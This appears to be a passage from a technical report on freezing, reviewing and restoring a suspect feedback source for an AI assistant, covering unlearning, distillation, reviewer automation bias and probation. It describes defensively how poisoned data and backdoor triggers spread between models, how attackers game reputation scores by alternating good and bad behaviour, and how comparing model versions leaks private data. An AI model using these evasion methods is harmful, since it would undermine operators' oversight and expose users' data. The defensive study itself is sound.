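| Retrained | 73.3% | 78.6% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 60.4% | 76.0% | 96.7% | 89.1% |
| Estimated shift in weights | 74.4% | 78.4% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Gradient ascent removed too much from one network and too little from the other. On the photographs, shifting the weights came close to matching retraining, but it lost 4.6 points of accuracy on new house numbers. But with a larger network on the same photographs, the approximate methods kept accuracy on new images at about 75 per cent, while retraining cut it from 81 to 67. The company could not tell which of these outcomes it had without retraining a model for comparison, which it was trying to avoid.

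Some unlearning programs use only the trained model and the data to be removed, which would let the company discard everything else. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that this cannot always work. One of their examples is a learner that keeps only the smallest number labelled "yes". Suppose one dataset has "yes" labels at 3, 4 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. Both produce the same model, 3. Retraining without the 3 would give 4 for the first dataset and 8 for the second, but a program given only the model and the number to remove would have the same input in both cases, so it could not produce the right result for both.

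This result covers particular learning methods and requires a guarantee for every possible dataset, so it does not rule out useful results on a given language model. But training can discard information needed to remove a source's influence correctly later, so the company should keep the other organisations' votes and its old checkpoints at least until the reviewer decides.

### Influence that has reached other models

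Companies often use *distillation*, which means training a smaller model, the *student*, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the *teacher*. If the company had used the assistant's answers to train a version for phones, that version could carry Organisation A's influence even though it was never trained on Organisation A's votes. Restoring the assistant from a clean checkpoint would not change the phone version.

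The influence can also come back. Ding and colleagues studied *mutual distillation*, in which a server's large model teaches smaller models on clients' devices and then learns from their outputs. In one test, the data to be removed paired a trigger phrase with a wrong answer. After a removal method corrected only the server's model, that model's error rate on trigger prompts rose again by as much as 24 percentage points, on average, over the next ten rounds.

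Whether the remaining influence fades or grows depends on how the models exchange knowledge. Averaging the weights of several models spreads influence without increasing the total. Distillation copies it, because the teacher keeps what it passes on. Suppose that every model has the same amount of unwanted influence, keeps 90 per cent of it after each round of its own training, and takes in extra copies from other models. Each round multiplies the influence by

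0.9 × (1 + extra copies)

As an illustration, if the extra copies add 5 per cent, the influence is multiplied by 0.945 each round and fades. If they add 15 per cent, the multiplier is 1.035 and the influence grows by 3.5 per cent a round. In the second case, correcting only some of the models fails in the long run unless the server also blocks the copying.

HERD, the system that Ding and colleagues propose, keeps a record of which model learned from which. Every transfer already passes through the server, so the record needs no extra communication. When a removal request arrives, HERD uses the record to estimate how much influence each model holds and how widely that model would spread it. It then looks for the set of models that takes the least work to correct while keeping the expected total influence below a limit. To correct a student, the server sends it the corrected teacher's answers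 to the prompts that had carried the unwanted content.

The server also compares all later transfers with the removed data and drops outputs that carry the same content. This screening is less reliable between models built from the same base model, because such models can pass on traits that do not appear in the text, as with the German-speaking habit hidden in lists of numbers. HERD estimates this hidden transfer in advance by planting harmless invented facts and measuring how far they spread.

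A client that was offline when the request arrived may return with an old student model. The server looks up when that client last exchanged knowledge and estimates how much influence the model still carries. If the likely effect on the other models is too large, the server corrects the student model before accepting anything from it. Otherwise, the server admits the client and screens its transfers.

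In the simulation, HERD left 18 to 52 per cent less total influence than the best competing method and used 2 to 3 per cent as much computation as retraining. But when the request covered one client's data, the competing method kept the teacher from relearning anything, while HERD let the teacher's score rise by about half a point. The tests ran for 20 rounds and mostly used facts about invented authors, so they give little information about influence on a model's tastes or opinions.

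HERD is designed for permanent removal, so it needs two changes to support a suspension. The server should keep the outputs it screens out instead of discarding them, and save a copy of each student before correcting it. HERD also needs the removed data for its comparisons. The company already has Organisation A's votes, but a suspected client in federated learning might refuse to hand over its data.

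### The privacy cost of keeping two versions

Anyone who can query a model both before and after a removal can learn more about the remaining data than from either version alone. Xue and colleagues tested this with an attacker trying to determine whether a particular image was in the training data. Because the networks had memorised their training images, their confidence on these changed little after the removal, and the attacker used the larger change on other images to tell the two groups apart.

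The risk falls on people who did not ask for any removal. With both versions of the small network, the attacker was right about 91 per cent of the photographs, compared with 82 per cent using only the original and 83 per cent using only the retrained version. For house numbers, having both versions raised the figure from about 70 to 82 per cent. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

These networks classified every training image correctly but only 81 to 93 per cent of new ones, so models that memorise less may reveal less. The attacker also knew the networks' design and how the researchers had trained them. Adding noise during training made the attack little better than guessing, but it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 33 to 43 percentage points.

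Even perfect retraining can expose the data of people who did not withdraw. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the publisher uses the lower of the two middle values when the number of people is even. The published median is 40. If the person earning 60 withdraws, it becomes 30, which reveals the salary of someone who stayed. The paper also proves that, for one specially constructed task, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset by withdrawing them one at a time and looking at each new result. Nobody has shown that this works on a chat assistant, but the risk is a reason not to publish a new model after every freeze. Otherwise, someone with several accounts could get them frozen one by one and compare the versions.

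To keep outsiders from querying both versions, the company should serve one, store the other where only the review team can use it, and avoid switching back and forth. Even a single switch lets anyone who saved the earlier answers compare the two versions. The attack by Xue and colleagues needs the model's exact probabilities, so returning only the text of an answer would make the attack harder.

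### When unlearning should wait

Unlearning becomes irreversible only when the company overwrites the original weights or deletes the source's data. The company can therefore try any method on a copy as soon as the source is flagged. If the suspected harm is serious, it can also start serving that copy or an older checkpoint that same day, so it can usually protect users without destroying the original weights or the data.

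Permanent deletion should wait for the reviewer whenever there is a real chance that the source is sound, as with Organisation A. Deleting the original model would also remove evidence, because comparing it with a clean branch is the most direct way to see how Organisation A's votes changed the assistant. The earlier rule for deleting data applies here too, but the drawbacks of keeping everything now include storing a second model and the risk that someone gains access to both.

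Two situations can justify deleting sooner. The law may require the company to erase certain data, and an internal review does not extend the deadline. Or the stored material may be dangerous in itself, such as stolen medical records that the model can repeat word for word. The risk that another team deploys a compromised checkpoint by mistake is a weaker reason, since the company can lock the file.

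If the reviewer confirms the freeze, the company should switch to the clean version at once but keep the old weights until the appeal period ends. It should then delete them, because any version it keeps could leak.

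## The human review that confirms or reverses a freeze

In the running example, about one flagged organisation in four is bad, so a reviewer who agreed with every flag would be wrong about three times out of four. The company can reduce such mistakes by controlling what the reviewer sees and in what order, and by employing enough reviewers to keep up.

### What the reviewer receives

The review file should include a random sample of all Organisation A's votes, because the votes that raised the flag would make A look guilty whether or not anyone had manipulated them. If 5 per cent of A's votes are bad, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 1 per cent are bad, the chance falls to 45 per cent, so a sample with no bad votes does little to clear a source suspected of planting a few backdoor examples.

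The company can mix the sample with other organisations' votes on similar questions, remove the names, and ask the reviewer which votes look unreasonable. If the reviewer objects to A's votes no more often than to the others, that counts in A's favour.

| Part of the file | What it contains for Organisation A |
|---|---|
| Flagged votes | The supplier-related votes, and the rule that they triggered |
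| Random sample | 60 votes from the whole period, mixed with other organisations' votes |
| History | Earlier flags and their outcomes, changes of staff or software |
| Innocent explanations | The supplier's prices and delivery record, and whether similar organisations also prefer it |
| Effect of each decision | What the assistant loses without a sound A, and what a bad A could do if it returned |
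| Unknowns | Whether anyone pays the staff for votes, and how reliable the monitoring program is for organisations of A's size |

Someone has to look for innocent explanations, because the monitoring program searches only for signs of trouble. Many review tools save time by hiding whatever the software did not flag. *GAZE* (Krishna, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-screening system that takes reviewers straight to flagged segments, which cut viewing time by about 30 per cent on recordings of one to eight hours. That works for finding faces to blur, but a reviewer who sees only flagged material cannot tell how typical it is.

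The file should also state how often flags are wrong, although a warning alone gives limited protection. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. Participants misclassified 35 per cent of those samples without a warning and 32 per cent with one, compared with 4 per cent for participants working without the AI. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when error rates were 24 per cent without it and 15 per cent with it.

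### What the reviewer can decide

The reviewer can confirm or reverse the freeze. Confirming it removes the source, subject to appeal, and reversing it starts probation. A reviewer who finds a specific cause, such as a supplier's competition that awards prizes for votes, can narrow the freeze to supplier-related votes. The reviewer can also ask for more evidence, but the request should name the evidence and set a new deadline so that it doesn't become a way to avoid deciding.

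Munirathinam's format for reviewing memory records stores the decision, the reviewer's identity, the time and an optional reason. Krishna and colleagues also store the item's state before and after each decision, with a code for the reason. For a freeze, the company should require a reason and save a copy of the file exactly as the reviewer saw it.

The saved file matters because a written reason is weak evidence of how someone decided. In Wu's experiment, people did not notice 91 per cent of swapped preferences. Their explanations for choices they had not made were about as long as those for their actual choices and took about as long to write.

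### How often people defer to a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automatic recommendations and discount evidence against them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured it by asking 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told the workers that every figure came from an AI, but they had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

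Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that they had to understand the task's definitions to spot. Deciding whether votes reflect an honest preference is more like spotting this last kind of error.

Some participants, chosen at random, had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so they missed more errors but were no less accurate overall. If the company's form confirmed a freeze with one click but required a written argument to reverse it, reviewers would probably reverse too few. Both decisions should take the same effort. Paying for accuracy may not help, since a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

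Inaccurate AI predictions can also mislead experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's prediction. The predictions improved the estimates overall, but inaccurate ones led experts to abandon correct initial estimates at a rate of about 7 per cent. A time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Hurrying reviewers to clear a backlog could have a similar effect.

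Learning about AI may not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial that tested this with physicians in Pakistan. The newsletter AI-Rx, in what appears to be an account of the same trial, reports that physicians who could consult error-free AI suggestions averaged 84.9 per cent accuracy. Those whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of six cases averaged 73.3 per cent. The newsletter reports a drop of 14 percentage points but does not explain why this exceeds the 11.6-point difference between the two averages.

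*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older experiment that found much larger effects. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly in ordinary conditions, but only 46 per cent when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, so the experiment may overstate the effect in a clinic.

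People seem to defer less to AI when the task is part of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in experiments where experts did familiar work, while many of the experiments that showed the bias recruited online workers with no stake in the result. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, and contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI. The company should therefore choose reviewers who know how offices buy supplies, and measure their error rate instead of using one from medical studies.

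The company cannot tell whether its reviewers are checking freezes carefully just by counting how often they overrule the program. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully, and the researchers could not tell which. If the company's reviewers begin to reverse fewer freezes, the company will not be able to tell either, unless some of the cases they review have known answers.

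### Judging before seeing the score

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation may keep them from accepting it automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested measures of this kind, called *cognitive forcing*. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did, mainly among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

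This result does not always hold. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias among 373 participants assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, experts judged every image alone two weeks before they saw the AI's prediction, yet the prediction influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did.

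*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 physicians. Those who saw an AI's diagnosis first averaged 85 per cent and those who judged first averaged 82 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI alone scored nearly 90 per cent, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. The company's flags are wrong 74 per cent of the time, so showing them to reviewers first is more dangerous.

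In the same trial, transcripts suggested that the AI's diagnosis, which was meant to be independent, drew on the physician's answers when it could see them. The company should therefore compute the source's score in advance and hide it until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision based on the unlabelled votes. The reviewer can then see the score and the flagged votes, and change the decision if this evidence justifies it.

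This order takes so little effort that it is worth adopting even though the evidence for it is mixed. It also gives the company two decisions to compare, so it can count how often the score changes a reviewer's mind and, once the truth is known, check whether the change was an improvement. Reviewers will still know that each case is in the queue because it was flagged, unless the company adds some unflagged sources.

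### What reviewer errors do to 35 flagged sources

Of the 35 flagged organisations in the earlier example, 9 are bad and 26 are sound. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the bad ones and clear 90 per cent of the sound ones (both illustrative), the average result is as follows.

| | Removed | Restored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 7.2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| Sound | 2.6 | 23.4 | 26 |
| Total | 9.8 | 25.2 | 35 |

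Reviewers restore most of the sound organisations, but more than a quarter of those they remove are sound, and about 7 per cent of those they restore are bad. With the earlier values for daily harm and benefit (H = 20 and B = 1), restoring all 25 at full weight would produce 23 units of benefit and 36 of harm each day. That is worse than leaving them all frozen, so even a careful reviewer's approval does not justify restoring full influence immediately. It would do so only if reviewers caught at least 87 per cent of the bad organisations.

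Automation bias can make reviewers look better than they are if a company counts only the bad organisations they catch. Suppose reviewers agree with the flag without thinking in 30 per cent of cases and judge the rest as accurately as before. They now catch 7.7 bad organisations instead of 7.2, but wrongly remove 9.6 sound ones instead of 2.6.

A second reviewer can reduce either kind of error, depending on the rule for combining their decisions.

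| Rule | Bad sources restored | Sound sources removed | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 1.8 | 2.6 | 35 |
| Remove only if two reviewers agree | 3.2 | 0.3 | 45 |
| Restore only if two reviewers agree | 0.4 | 4.9 | 60 |
| Two reviewers decide, and a third settles disagreements | 0.9 | 0.7 | 78 |

The company could require two reviewers to approve a removal, since ten extra reviews prevent nearly all wrongful removals. More bad sources would then return, and probation and caps would have to limit their influence. If a source is suspected of planting a backdoor, it is safer to require two reviewers to approve its restoration.

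These figures hold only if the reviewers make independent mistakes. Two people who read the same misleading file will often make the same mistake, and the second may defer to the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports an experiment in which second readers had about twice the odds of a correct final decision when a wrong first opinion came from an AI instead of a person. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's decision, and should get a new random sample of votes.

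### Keeping up with the flags

If the program flags 35 organisations every week, seven new cases arrive each working day. For a single queue, a simple formula gives the average time from flag to decision:

time in days = 1 / (cases the reviewers can decide per day − cases arriving per day)

Multiplying this time by the number of arrivals per day gives the average number of sources waiting or under review.

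| Capacity per working day | Average time to a decision | Sources waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 days | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1 day | 7 |
| 7.5 | 2 days | 14 |
| 6 | No stable average | Grows by one a day |

When a review team is near its limit, a small loss of capacity makes delays much longer. Going from 8 cases a day to 7.5 doubles the delay, and one reviewer's holiday could push the team below 7, where the queue keeps growing. A team with exactly enough capacity for the average week will also fall behind, because it can't save idle hours from quiet weeks for busy ones.

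The formula assumes that flags arrive at random times and that some reviews take much longer than others. If the company's program instead flags all 35 organisations just before the weekend's training, a team that steadily decides eight cases a day will finish in 4.4 days, and the average case will wait 2.25 days. The sound organisations can then rejoin the next weekend's run, having missed only one. If the team decides six a day, five cases are left over each week, and the backlog reaches 50 after ten weeks.

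A detector fault can overwhelm even a well-staffed team. If the false-flag rate rose to 30 per cent for a single week, the program would flag 306 organisations, 271 more than usual. If the team could complete only one review a day beyond its usual load, it would need 271 working days to catch up. The company should treat such a surge as a single case about the detector. A reviewer can examine a random sample of the flagged organisations and, if nearly all are sound, reverse the whole batch of freezes.

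Reducing the number of cases is often better than speeding up the reviews. The second automatic check described earlier would cut new cases from 35 a week to about 13, so even a team that could decide only six a day would easily keep up. However, the check would also miss about one bad organisation a week.

The order of review also matters. It may seem natural to start with the most suspicious source, but its freeze already prevents new harm, so delay mainly hurts sources that are sound. With p, B and D as before (D is the daily harm from what a bad source has already taught the model), a day's delay costs

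(1 − p)B + pD

For an ordinary organisation with p = 0.26, B = 1 and no lasting harm, this is 0.74 units. If the organisation is the assistant's only source of feedback in Welsh and B is 10, the figure rises to 7.4. A suspected backdoor could also deserve early review, because D may be large until the company replaces the model. If some cases take much longer to review than others, the company should divide each case's figure by its expected review time. It should also raise each case's priority as it ages, or small organisations' cases might never be reviewed.

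### When time runs out

Every freeze needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes without a decision.

| Default | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The source stays frozen | No new harm | A sound source can stay out indefinitely |
| The source returns under a cap | A sound source regains some influence | An attacker can get back in by waiting |
| The case goes to a senior reviewer, and the source stays frozen | A named person has to decide | It fails if too many cases go unreviewed |

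Leaving the source frozen without a further deadline amounts to deleting it, though it looks cautious. The source has no influence, its votes in the hold buffer go out of date, and the company may eventually erase them to save space or comply with a retention limit. With B = 1, the loss from a sound source's absence reaches 300 units after 300 days, as much as the earlier example assumed for deleting it. The source would in effect be removed without the human decision that removal is supposed to require.

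Returning the source under a cap makes sense only when suspicion is weak. Under the earlier assumption that harm grows with the square of the weight, a source with a 26 per cent chance of being bad is expected to do more harm than good at any weight above 0.14. An automatic return also lets software restore a source without a person's approval. An attacker could exploit this by triggering enough flags on other organisations to delay its own review. If the company allows automatic returns at all, a person should define in advance which weak flags qualify.

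For other sources, escalation is the best default because it keeps the source frozen and makes a senior reviewer responsible for ending the freeze. The senior reviewer also needs a deadline. With a capacity of six, about one case a day would overflow, which one person could handle, but a surge of hundreds would only move the backlog to the senior reviewer. If escalated cases also start to miss their deadlines, the company should hire more reviewers or stop freezing sources on weak flags.

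### Conflicts of interest and appeals

Neither the people who built the monitoring program nor the salesperson who manages Organisation A's contract should decide whether the program's flags were right. A reviewer with ties to the favoured supplier or one of its rivals should pass the case to someone else. Targets can also create a conflict of interest. Reviewers who are rewarded for the number of bad sources they find gain by confirming freezes, and those rewarded for speed gain by accepting the program's recommendation.

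When a source is a person or an organisation, the company should promptly tell it about the freeze, including what data is covered, when to expect a decision and how to respond. Organisation A may have evidence that the company cannot get elsewhere, such as delivery records that explain why its staff like the supplier. If the source is a sensor or a website, the company should notify whoever runs it.

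Notifying a source about its freeze also warns any attacker involved. The company can limit this risk by naming the topic of concern without revealing the exact votes or threshold that triggered the flag. If even that would let the source destroy evidence, the company can save a copy before sending the notice. A short delay to do this is reasonable, but the source needs to be told eventually so that it can challenge the freeze.

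An appeal should go to a reviewer who had no part in the first decision. Suppose 80 per cent of the wrongly removed organisations and half of the rightly removed ones appeal, and the new reviewer is as accurate as the first but makes independent mistakes. Appeals would then restore about 1.9 of the 2.6 wrongly removed organisations and 0.7 of the 7.2 rightly removed ones. Appeals do not help wrongly removed organisations that never file one, so the company should not treat a lack of appeals as proof that its removals were right.

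### Learning from past decisions

After hundreds of reviews, the company might want software to repeat reviewers' usual decisions, as Munirathinam's optional approval feature does. The software would learn the reviewers' mistakes along with their good judgments.

*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) analyses a system that sends uncertain cases to human experts and uses their decisions as training labels. In the paper's simplified model, each expert is always right about one group of cases and right half the time about the other. If 80 per cent of the experts are biased against the same group, choosing an expert at random gives 60 per cent accuracy for that group and 90 per cent for the other. The paper proves that training on the experts' combined decisions does not shrink this gap, because the system treats the majority's errors as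 correct answers.

If most of the company's reviewers distrusted small organisations, software that learned from them would too, and the log would show reviewers and software consistently agreeing. Automation bias could create a similar loop even if reviewers had no prejudice against any group. They would accept the program's flags, and the new software would learn from those decisions to treat the flags as reliable.

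Keswani and colleagues propose starting with information about which experts suit which cases, such as by matching their backgrounds to the subject. The company could send flags on Welsh-language votes to reviewers who read Welsh, and use their decisions for training. It could also use a check from Krishna and colleagues, whose system sends a fixed share of accepted items to another reviewer who does not see the first decision.

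It is safer to use the learned predictions to help order the queue, since they estimate which frozen sources are likely to be sound. The software should not show the prediction before the reviewer makes a provisional decision, and a person should still decide every restoration and removal.

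## Restoring a source after review

Suppose the reviewer clears Organisation A after three weeks. Its votes were left out of the training runs in weeks 30, 31 and 32, and the company wants to use them again from week 33. Restoring the weight is easy, but the freeze affected several other things.

| What comes back | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Weight | Reload the value saved before the freeze, with any cap that still applies for another reason |
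| Trust record | Mark the flag as mistaken so that it does not count against A, but keep it for measuring the monitoring program's errors |
| Access | Take A off every copy of the freeze list, and tell any partner that received notice of the freeze |
| Stored notes | Make A's notes visible again, and have the assistant rewrite the summaries that left them out |
| Held data | Decide what to do with the 300 votes in the hold buffer |

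The assistant should write new summaries because the ones from before the freeze lack whatever other organisations have added since.

Some systems also reduce a source's trust while it is absent. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) describes a federated system that lowers a client's trust by about 2 per cent for every round it misses, so a 35-round freeze would halve it. Here the loss is temporary, because the server recalculates trust when the client returns, mainly from the client's latest update. A system that carries the lower score forward should stop this decay during a freeze, so that a slow review does not penalise a sound source.

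Even if the company restores everything in the table, it will not get the model it would have had without the freeze, because the order of training matters. Suppose training on A's votes moves one of the model's weights halfway towards 10, and training on everyone else's votes moves it halfway towards 0. If the weight starts at 0 and A's votes come first, they move it to 5, and the other votes then move it to 2.5. If A's votes come last, the weight ends at 5.

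The company could get closer by reloading the week 29 model and repeating three weekends of training with A's votes included. This is rarely worthwhile for the sake of one organisation among a thousand. The result would still differ, because during the freeze A's staff were voting on answers from an assistant that had not learned from their latest votes.

### Using the held data

The company can discard the 300 held votes, add them all to the next training run, or spread them over several runs. It can also screen them again before using any. The table uses an assumed rejection rate of one in ten for this screening.

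| Policy | A's votes in week 33 | A's votes in each of weeks 34 to 38 | Held votes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Replay at once | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Replay over six weeks | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Screen again, then replay over six weeks | 145 | 145 | 270 |

Discarding the votes loses little here, since A will send another 300 in the next three weeks. Discarding would be a bad choice for data that nobody can collect again, such as a sensor's readings from a storm. It makes more sense for data that go out of date quickly, including votes on answers the assistant no longer gives.

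Replaying the votes at once raises A's share of that weekend's training from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent. This may not matter for a single organisation, but if a detector fault froze about 300 organisations for three weeks, replaying everything at once would add 90,000 votes to the usual 100,000. Spreading them over six weeks would add 15,000 each weekend.

Spreading out the held votes also lets the company stop partway. If A fails a check after two weeks, 200 of its held votes are still in the buffer. However, spreading them out does not reduce the total number of votes, so it gives little protection against a backdoor that needs only a certain number of examples.

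The reviewer cleared A based on the votes in the review file, but most of the held votes arrived later. If A's staff knew that the company always replays held data after a successful review, they could have sent hostile votes during the freeze. The company should therefore screen the held votes again and spread out the replay of those that pass, unless they are too old to be useful.

### How reputation recovers

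Many federated systems give each client a reputation score that falls after bad behaviour and rises after good behaviour. Assumpcao and Villas (2024), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, use a simple version:

after a bad round: new reputation = old reputation × penalty factor

after a good round: new reputation = old reputation × recovery factor, up to a maximum of 1

The penalty factor is below 1 and the recovery factor is above 1. With illustrative values of 0.5 and 1.1, one penalty cuts a reputation of 1 to 0.5, and the client needs eight good rounds to get back to 1. Three penalties cut a reputation of 1 to 0.125, and recovery then takes 22 good rounds.

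The researchers used a much more forgiving penalty factor of 0.85 and recovery factor of 1.2, so one good round fully repairs one penalty. Encryption hides individual updates from their server to protect the clients' data. If the model's average error rises by more than 25 per cent, the server discards the round, reloads the last good model and penalises every client that took part. Honest clients therefore lose reputation when they share a round with an attacker, and the high recovery factor lets them regain it.

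This worked in a test with 11 honest clients and one attacker, where the attacker's reputation stayed around 0.05 and the honest clients' reputations stayed at 0.85 or above. More attackers would make it harder to tell them from honest clients. With these factors, a client's reputation tends to fall if more than 53 per cent of its rounds are bad. If the server chose six of 12 clients at random and two were attackers, an honest client would share 73 per cent of its rounds with at least one of them. Honest clients' reputations would then fall too, at least until the server chose the attackers less often.

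Some systems offer no recovery. *AntiFLipper* (2025) describes a defence that counts the rounds in which a client's trust is very low, and good rounds do not reset the count. After six such rounds, the server sets the client's trust to zero and permanently excludes it. An honest client that had a bad round 2.6 per cent of the time would reach six after about 230 rounds on average, so in a long enough run this rule would exclude nearly every client.

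*DROP* (2025) uses penalties and rewards to avoid permanently excluding honest clients that it flags in only a few rounds. Its detector compares groups of clients and can flag the wrong group when attackers outnumber honest clients. The paper estimates that this could happen in about a third of rounds in one setting.

### Two ways to get stuck at the bottom

The company should store the freeze as a separate on/off setting and leave Organisation A's old reputation score untouched. If it froze Organisation A by overwriting the score with 0, the score would stay at 0 however many good weeks followed, because each good week only multiplies it by 1.1.

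A low score can also slow its own recovery if it reduces how often a client takes part, as it does in the system by Assumpcao and Villas. Suppose a server chooses ten of 1,000 clients each round, in proportion to reputation. A client with full reputation takes part about once every 100 rounds, but one with a reputation of 0.125 takes part only about once every 800. With a recovery factor of 1.1, the second client needs 22 good rounds to regain full reputation. Accumulating them would take about 7,700 rounds, compared with 2,200 if the server ignored reputation when choosing clients.

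The server can score a frozen client without using its update. In Shrestha and Joshi's system, before the server decides whether to include an update, it adds the update to the current model and measures the change in accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. It could test a frozen client's update the same way, record the score, and discard the update. The client would then build a record without influencing the model.

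An honest client with unusual data can lower accuracy on its own, so the server compares each update with the others from that round. It rejects an update only if its effect is far worse than is typical, or if its direction and size are too unusual. In a test on handwritten digits with 50 clients, ten of which mislabelled every image, the server rejected 96 per cent of hostile updates and kept 90 per cent of honest ones. When the clients' data differed more, these figures fell to 89 and 77 per cent.

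A source should therefore not have to pass every round. If an honest client has a 90 per cent chance of passing each round, independently of the others, it has only a 43 per cent chance of passing eight in a row, but a 96 per cent chance of passing at least six of eight. For the more varied data, the chances are 12 and 73 per cent. Failures may be concentrated in a few clients, as they were in the FedMAST tests described earlier, and those clients would have lower chances than these.

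Organisation A's 100 votes among 100,000 would affect accuracy too little for this test to measure. The company can instead keep asking A's staff to vote on answers that the company's own experts have already rated, and score those votes without training on them.

### Probation in steps

About 7 per cent of the organisations restored in the earlier example are bad, so the company should not give them full influence at once. In *FLARE*, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) describe a server that fully includes trusted federated clients, partly includes suspicious ones and excludes untrusted ones. They argue that a fixed choice between inclusion and exclusion can permanently shut out honest clients that had a temporary network fault or hold unusual data. The company could use partial inclusion, divided into several steps, for sources on probation.

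The earlier formula for the best cap gives the size of each step. It assumes that harm grows with the square of the weight, and the values for daily harm and benefit are again H = 20 and B = 1. Suppose that each check has three possible results, with these illustrative probabilities:

| Result of the check | Sound source | Bad source | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80% | 50% | The source moves up a step |
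| Unclear | 18% | 18% | It stays at the same step |
| Fail | 2% | 32% | The company freezes it and opens a new review |

Each pass makes it less likely that the source is bad, which justifies a higher weight.

| Checks passed | Chance that the source is bad | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 4.6% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 1 |

If a source fails its first check, the chance that it is bad rises to 55 per cent, which easily justifies another freeze. Of the 25 restored organisations, about 22 sound ones and 0.4 bad ones would eventually reach full weight. Without probation, 1.8 bad ones would have full weight from the start. However, about 1.7 sound organisations would fail a check and go through a second review.

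If each check covers two weeks of votes, a sound source will usually finish probation in six to eight weeks. The company can release the held votes over the same period, at the same reduced weight.

If harm grows only in proportion to the weight, restoring the source in partial steps does not help. The company should then keep the source's influence at zero and score its items without training on them until the chance that the source is bad falls below 4.8 per cent. In this example, that takes one pass. If the company suspected a backdoor, it should also limit how many items it accepts in total during probation, since lowering their weight may not be enough.

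The checks should go beyond the test that raised the flag. For Organisation A, they could combine the expert-rated answers with the share of votes that favour the supplier. For a device, they could include the checks Puppala suggests before quarantine, such as making the device prove again that its software is genuine. The company should also look at all the probation data together, because an attack can be designed to avoid detection in any single round. Younesi and colleagues built a test attack of this kind, which mixes an honest update with a small, constant push in one direction.

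The unclear result prevents a source from switching back and forth between freezing and release. For example, a source's weekly suspicion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, might average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the company froze the source above 0.5 and released it below 0.5, the source would change state about 26 times a year. If the company instead froze it only above 0.6 and raised its influence only below 0.4, each would happen in about 2 per cent of weeks.

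With the wider gap, however, this source would stay on the same step for about 22 weeks on average. After three or four unclear results in a row, a reviewer should decide. The company could also average the scores over four weeks, which would halve the random variation and let it use a narrower gap.

### Sources that behave well to regain influence

An attacker can behave well during probation and then resume the attack, or alternate between good and bad behaviour indefinitely. With the factors used by Assumpcao and Villas, a client that misbehaves every second round keeps a reputation between 0.85 and 1. With the harsher factors of 0.5 and 1.1, it could still misbehave every ninth round and fully recover in between.

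Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, analyse a trust ledger that makes such behaviour harder. For each source of documents that an AI system searches, the ledger keeps one running total for items judged hostile and another for items judged harmless. After each judgment, it reduces the hostile total by 0.5 per cent and the harmless total by 2 per cent, then adds 1 to the relevant total. Good behaviour therefore fades from the record four times as fast as bad behaviour.

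The estimated chance that the source's next item is hostile is

hostile total / (hostile total + harmless total)

The source is neutral when its predicted share of hostile items equals the *base rate*, the share that the system predicts for a source with no record. In a simulation with a base rate of 34.3 per cent, a source with the best possible record could send 19 items that reviewers judged hostile before it fell back to neutral. With a base rate of 5 per cent, it fell back after three.

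Only judged items count. If reviewers check one item in ten, a source will have sent about 190 hostile items by the time they have judged 19, which is more than the 100 that were enough in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues.

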